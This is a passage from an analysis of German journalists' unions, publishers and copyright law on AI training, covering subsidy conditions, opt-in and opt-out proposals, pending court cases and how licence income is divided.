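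This argument has merit, because a publisher whose income falls every year can't pay the same newsroom forever, and a union agreement won't bring readers back. But the same BDZV/Retresco report concedes that AI has brought publishers efficiency and hardly any new revenue. If so, the financial benefit for now comes mainly from lower costs, and most newsroom costs are wages. Reporters get more time for research only if the publisher keeps them on after software takes over their routine work.

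Hansen rejects the financial argument in the cases of DuMont and Springer. He writes that neither company is in serious trouble, and that owners who are entitled to profits should also bear losses that don't threaten the company's existence. He gives no figures for either publisher, so readers can't check how much loss they could have absorbed. Hannibal DuMont Schütte, one of DuMont's owners, made a good case for local reporters in an anniversary supplement that appeared in September, as the RRG was closing. He called local coverage the company's unique selling point because AI cannot have much of the information it contains.

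### Public money for newsrooms that keep their staff

ver.di's demand for a "journalism check" on press subsidies would use public money where bargaining has failed. Christoph Schmitz-Dethlefsen, the member of ver.di's federal board responsible for media, told Menschen Machen Medien in October 2026 that a publisher cannot claim public money while continually thinning out its newsroom. He cited the 57 posts in Cologne. He didn't mention AI, and the condition would apply to job cuts whatever their cause, so nobody would have to prove that software was to blame.

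The BDZV's "press check" would put a duty on the government instead of the publishers. The dju and the BDZV agree on public funding but not on whether publishers should have to do anything for their newsrooms in return.

ver.di has not yet said how its check would work. A simple test would be the number of editorial posts before and after the subsidy, which has the advantage of not involving the state in what a paper prints. But a publisher could count its "Digital Content Specialists" as editorial staff and pass. A stricter test could also ask whether a collective agreement covers the posts, and DuMont's new subsidiary would find that harder to meet if its terms are as poor as Blümel describes.

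The check can also only apply if there is a subsidy. The federal government abandoned its last large subsidy plan, €220 million for publishers' digital transformation, in 2021 after constitutional objections. In autumn 2026, the BDZV was still asking for firm commitments.

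## What does the dju want when journalists' work is used to train AI?

AI companies have trained their models partly on journalists' articles, usually without asking or paying the writers. The dju's own position is unclear. A search found no dju text that sets out terms for AI training, and the union's five-point list may or may not cover the subject. The detailed demands come from other parts of ver.di and from the Initiative Urheberrecht, an alliance of creators' organisations.

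### Prior consent or a right to object

In its 2023 position paper, ver.di as a whole asked for an easy way to opt out of AI training. The union's arts section goes further in its flyer *Gute Arbeit in der Kultur stärken* and demands an opt-in, meaning developers need creators' permission before they use a work. It also wants developers to disclose training data that contain copyrighted works, and to pay creators through collecting societies, which license works and collect money for many authors at once. The section considers the situation "unacceptable" without rights and appropriate pay.

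If a journalist does nothing, the developer may use the article under an opt-out but not under an opt-in, so the two demands can't both be the final rule. ver.di could reasonably ask for an easy opt-out now and an opt-in later.

The arts section wants payment for AI training to work like the levy on copiers and other devices. That levy compensates authors because German law lets people make private copies without asking them. A similar levy on training would fit a law that gives creators payment but no right to refuse, but the section wants them to have that right.

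The Initiative Urheberrecht represents about 140,000 authors and performers through more than 40 member organisations. It is unconfirmed whether the dju or ver.di is a member, so the alliance's demands can't be assumed to be the union's. The alliance's "three-pillar model" of June 2025, set out by the lawyer Sabine Richly in *Generative KI*, covers new legislation, enforcement of the EU's AI Act, and lawsuits. Richly argues that existing copyright exceptions do not cover AI training, but she wants workable opt-outs as a basis for payment as long as the opposite view prevails. She also proposes statutory payments where individual licences are impractical, and would let creators leave the scheme if they can sell a licence directly. She reports that many authors reject a blanket scheme of "permitted, but paid".

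By February 2026 the alliance had hardened its position. Initiative Urheberrecht's *Leitplanken für generative KI* (2026), a statement to the Bundestag's culture committee, calls the opt-out a practical failure and demands an opt-in as the rule. The alliance argues that if nearly every rightholder would object anyway, the law should treat refusal as the normal case. For journalism, however, it suggests extended collective licences, which let a collecting society license works even by authors who have never joined it, unless those authors object. For many journalists this would work like an opt-out, but with pay for those who don't object.

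The alliance also wants to shift the burden of proof to AI developers. It cites as a model a French Senate bill under which a sign such as a suspiciously similar output would be enough for a court to presume that a developer had used a work, unless the developer proved otherwise. The AI Act currently requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but a reporter can't learn from that summary whether a developer used her article.

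### Why many journalists can't opt out

Before training, a developer's crawler downloads articles, and other software strips out menus and advertisements and stores the text in a dataset. The model then processes the text in small pieces, predicts what comes next, and adjusts its internal values when it is wrong. The download and the dataset are copies. People disagree more about whether the finished model also contains copies, though models can sometimes reproduce long passages almost word for word.

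Copying a work normally requires the rightholder's permission, but Section 44b of the German Copyright Act makes an exception for text and data mining, which it defines as automated analysis of digital works to obtain information, for instance about patterns and trends. The analyst must have lawful access to the works and must delete the copies once they are no longer needed for the analysis. Cornelißen (2026) writes in *EuGH-Gutachten* that the lawful access requirement rules out obvious pirate sites. The exception does not require payment.

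A rightholder can stop this use by declaring a reservation, which has to be machine-readable for works available online. A common method is a robots.txt file, which lists the parts of a website that crawlers should not access. A separate exception for scientific research, section 60d, applies even if the rightholder objects.

Only the website's operator can edit that file. A freelancer who sells the same report to five papers would need all five publishers, and any other site that republished the text, to declare a reservation. A publisher with exclusive rights may also be the one legally entitled to decide whether to declare one. A reservation declared today does not affect models that developers have already trained.

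A photographer's case against LAION, a non-profit that built a dataset of nearly six billion image-text pairs, illustrates this well. In 2021 LAION downloaded one of his pictures from a photo agency's website to check whether it matched its description, although the agency's terms prohibited automated access. In December 2025 the Hamburg appeal court ruled that this prohibition counted as the photographer's own reservation of rights, but that it was not machine-readable (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, *KI und Urheberrecht*, 2025). He therefore lost partly because of how his agency had set up its website.

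The same reasoning would probably apply to a newspaper. Its freelancers also benefit if the publisher declares a valid reservation, but they may have no practical way to object if the publisher makes a mistake or lifts the reservation after selling a licence.

### What the courts have decided so far

No final ruling yet settles whether the exception covers the training of generative AI.

| Case | Stage in early December 2026 | View of training so far |
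|---|---|---|
| Photographer v LAION | Awaiting the Federal Court of Justice | Exception covers preparing a dataset |
| GEMA v OpenAI | On appeal in Munich | Exception covers compiling the data, not training the model |
| GEMA v Suno | Munich ruling, not final | Suno needs permission for the disputed songs |
| Like Company v Google | Awaiting the EU Court of Justice | Its adviser considers training generally allowed |

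The main legal disagreement is whether training counts as "mining". The Initiative commissioned a study from Stober, a computer scientist, and Dornis, a lawyer. It relies on the study to argue that training goes beyond mining, because mining extracts information, whereas a generative model produces texts that compete with the originals. The weakness of this argument is that the statutory definition is based on what the analysis does and doesn't address whether its results may compete with the works.

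The Munich regional court took a middle position in November 2025, in a case brought by the music collecting society GEMA over song lyrics. According to the headnotes in the Bavarian case-law database, Gesetze Bayern (2025), the text and data mining exception covers copies that developers make when they compile training material, but not those they make during training, because training does more than prepare for mining. The court also held the operator liable when simple prompts produced protected text. In July 2026 the same court largely sided with GEMA against the music generator Suno over six songs, according to laut.de's *KI-Urteil* (2026).

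The opinion in the Google case supports the opposite view. Like Company, a Hungarian operator of news sites, says that Google used its articles to train the Gemini models and reproduced them in the chatbot's answers. On 3 November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an advocate general who advises the EU court, issued a non-binding opinion on how it should rule. He accepts that training involves copying but considers it generally lawful under the mining exception (Szpunar 2026, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*).

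The Advocate General nevertheless advises the court not to answer the questions about training. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) reports that there is no evidence that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. The Initiative's presumption of use would make such evidence less important. If the judges follow his advice, even the first EU judgment on generative AI will leave the training question open.

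Szpunar is more favourable to publishers on chatbot answers. They may have a claim if a chatbot retrieves an article and reuses its wording so recognisably that the user no longer needs to read the original. It also matters whether the chatbot got round a technical barrier such as a paywall. Facts remain free to use, so under this approach neither a reporter nor her publisher could object merely because a chatbot retold in its own words what she had spent three weeks finding out.

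The next decision may come from the Federal Court of Justice, which heard the LAION case on 3 September. The presiding judge confirmed that the download was a copy but left open whether an exception justified it, according to the news agency report in Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December as the date of the ruling. But the judges could first refer the case to the EU court, which would delay a final answer considerably.

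### Who gets the licence money

Even a clear victory over AI companies would not guarantee journalists any money, because the publisher usually negotiates the licence. EU law encourages such deals. Senftleben (2026) points out in *Wege zur KI-Grundvergütung für Kreative* that rightholders can use the opt-out to withdraw works from free mining, and that the current trend is towards individual licences. Individual licences suit a publisher with a large archive much better than a freelancer with two hundred articles spread over several papers.

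Richly complains that publishers such as Wolters Kluwer and Springer have made deals with AI providers without asking their authors or sharing the income with them. She cites company announcements, including one from Axel Springer about its 2023 partnership with OpenAI, but no accounts showing what authors received. Her June 2025 list of pending German cases includes lawsuits by journalists from the DJV against the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, with ver.di named in brackets.

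German law gives press publishers their own right, separate from the author's copyright, over how internet services use their publications online. Section 87k of the Copyright Act entitles authors to an appropriate share of the income from that right, which must be at least a third. Only a collecting society can claim this share. A publisher can agree a lower share only through a collective agreement or through remuneration rules negotiated with an authors' association.

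Most AI licence income probably falls outside this rule. In Szpunar's view, training is not an "online use" of a press publication, so a fee for training would not be income from the publisher's right. That right also expires two years after publication, which excludes most of an archive. A fee for letting a chatbot retrieve current articles fits section 87k much better. Publishers could therefore reduce what they owe by attributing most of a fee that covers both uses to training.

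Suppose a publisher licenses its archive of work by 2,000 authors for €3 million. All figures here are invented. In the second row, €600,000 of the fee is for chatbot answers based on recent articles.

| Rule | Authors' total | Average per author | Publisher keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third of the whole fee | €1,000,000 | €500 | €2,000,000 |
| One third of the part for chatbot answers | €200,000 | €100 | €2,800,000 |
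| All rights transferred for an earlier flat fee | €0 | €0 | €3,000,000 |

The second row is probably closest to what section 87k would require, before the collecting society deducts its costs. Even the €500 in the first row is modest for a career's worth of articles and would not replace much lost work. In the third row, the freelancer may still be able to claim more. Under section 32 of the Act, authors can demand a change to their contract if the agreed pay was not appropriate, and a flat fee has to give them an appropriate share of the expected total income. But each freelancer would have to make that claim against a client who may not hire them again.

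VG Wort, the collecting society for authors and publishers of texts, could spare journalists that confrontation. Through a partnership with the American Copyright Clearance Center, it already licenses companies to use its repertoire to develop, train and run AI systems internally, but the licence does not cover public chatbots. According to Richly, early offers from the collecting societies had not yet succeeded commercially by mid-2025.

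VG Wort can also license only the rights it has been given. GEMA addressed this by having composers sign supplementary agreements that transferred exclusive rights for AI training and output, according to LG München I's *Endurteil v. 31.07.2026* (2026). A journalist who has already transferred all rights to a publisher may have none left to give VG Wort.

A law could avoid this problem by separating the right to permit a use from the right to receive money for it. In Belgium, authors and performers whose work appears on online platforms and streaming services keep a claim to payment that they cannot sign away, even after transferring their other rights. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026), Szpunar finds that EU law does not in principle prevent this, although he objects to some details.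 The Belgian claim does not cover AI training, but a similar German claim that did would suit journalists better than section 87k.

### What AI companies and publishers reply

OpenAI disagreed with the Munich ruling and said it was considering an appeal, but stressed that it was willing to work with rights organisations, according to RTTNews' *German Court Rules Against OpenAI for Using Song Lyrics Without License in ChatGPT*. The DJV's chairman, Mika Beuster, called the training of AI models "intellectual property theft". The ruling does not support such a broad claim, because the court accepted the copying needed to compile the training data. Suno denies copying songs directly, though it admitted using "Forever Young" during development. LAION's lawyer called its work a textbook example of data mining.

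The developers also have a practical argument against individual consent. The law professor Katharina de la Durantaye (2026) told the Bundestag committee in *Stellungnahme für das öffentliche Fachgespräch des Ausschusses für Kultur und Medien* that training requires a very large number of protected works. No company could negotiate with every freelancer whose work appears on the web. This argument supports collective licences, but it does little to justify paying nothing.

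Publishers are on the journalists' side in this dispute. In its lobby register entry, the BDZV (2026) demands protection and appropriate payment for the press's "intellectual and organisational" work, and wants the AI Act implemented quickly. But the AI Act does not give anyone a right to payment, so the money would have to come from licences or a new law. The Initiative reports that federal justice minister Stefanie Hubig has said Germany will have to discuss legislation if the licence market does not pick up noticeably. Publishers pay for editing, legal checks and the archive itself, so they can fairly claim part of the income, but not all of it.

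### Public broadcasters' archives

Little is known about how AI companies have used the archives of ARD, ZDF and Deutschlandradio. *Stellungnahme 18/3732*, a submission to the state parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia, describes training large language models on journalistic content as a general practice. A limited search found no figures for the broadcasters' archives and no licence agreement covering them.

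In *Künstliche Intelligenz und Urheberrecht* (2025), the states' broadcasting commission (Rundfunkkommission) proposes a compromise between free use and prior consent. Under this "remuneration reservation", authors would let AI systems access their work but reserve the right to appropriate payment for training. This could suit broadcasters, which have a public mission to reach people and less reason than newspapers to restrict access to their content. But if authors had to declare the reservation on the website, a broadcaster's freelancers would face the same obstacle as newspaper freelancers, because the broadcaster runs the site.
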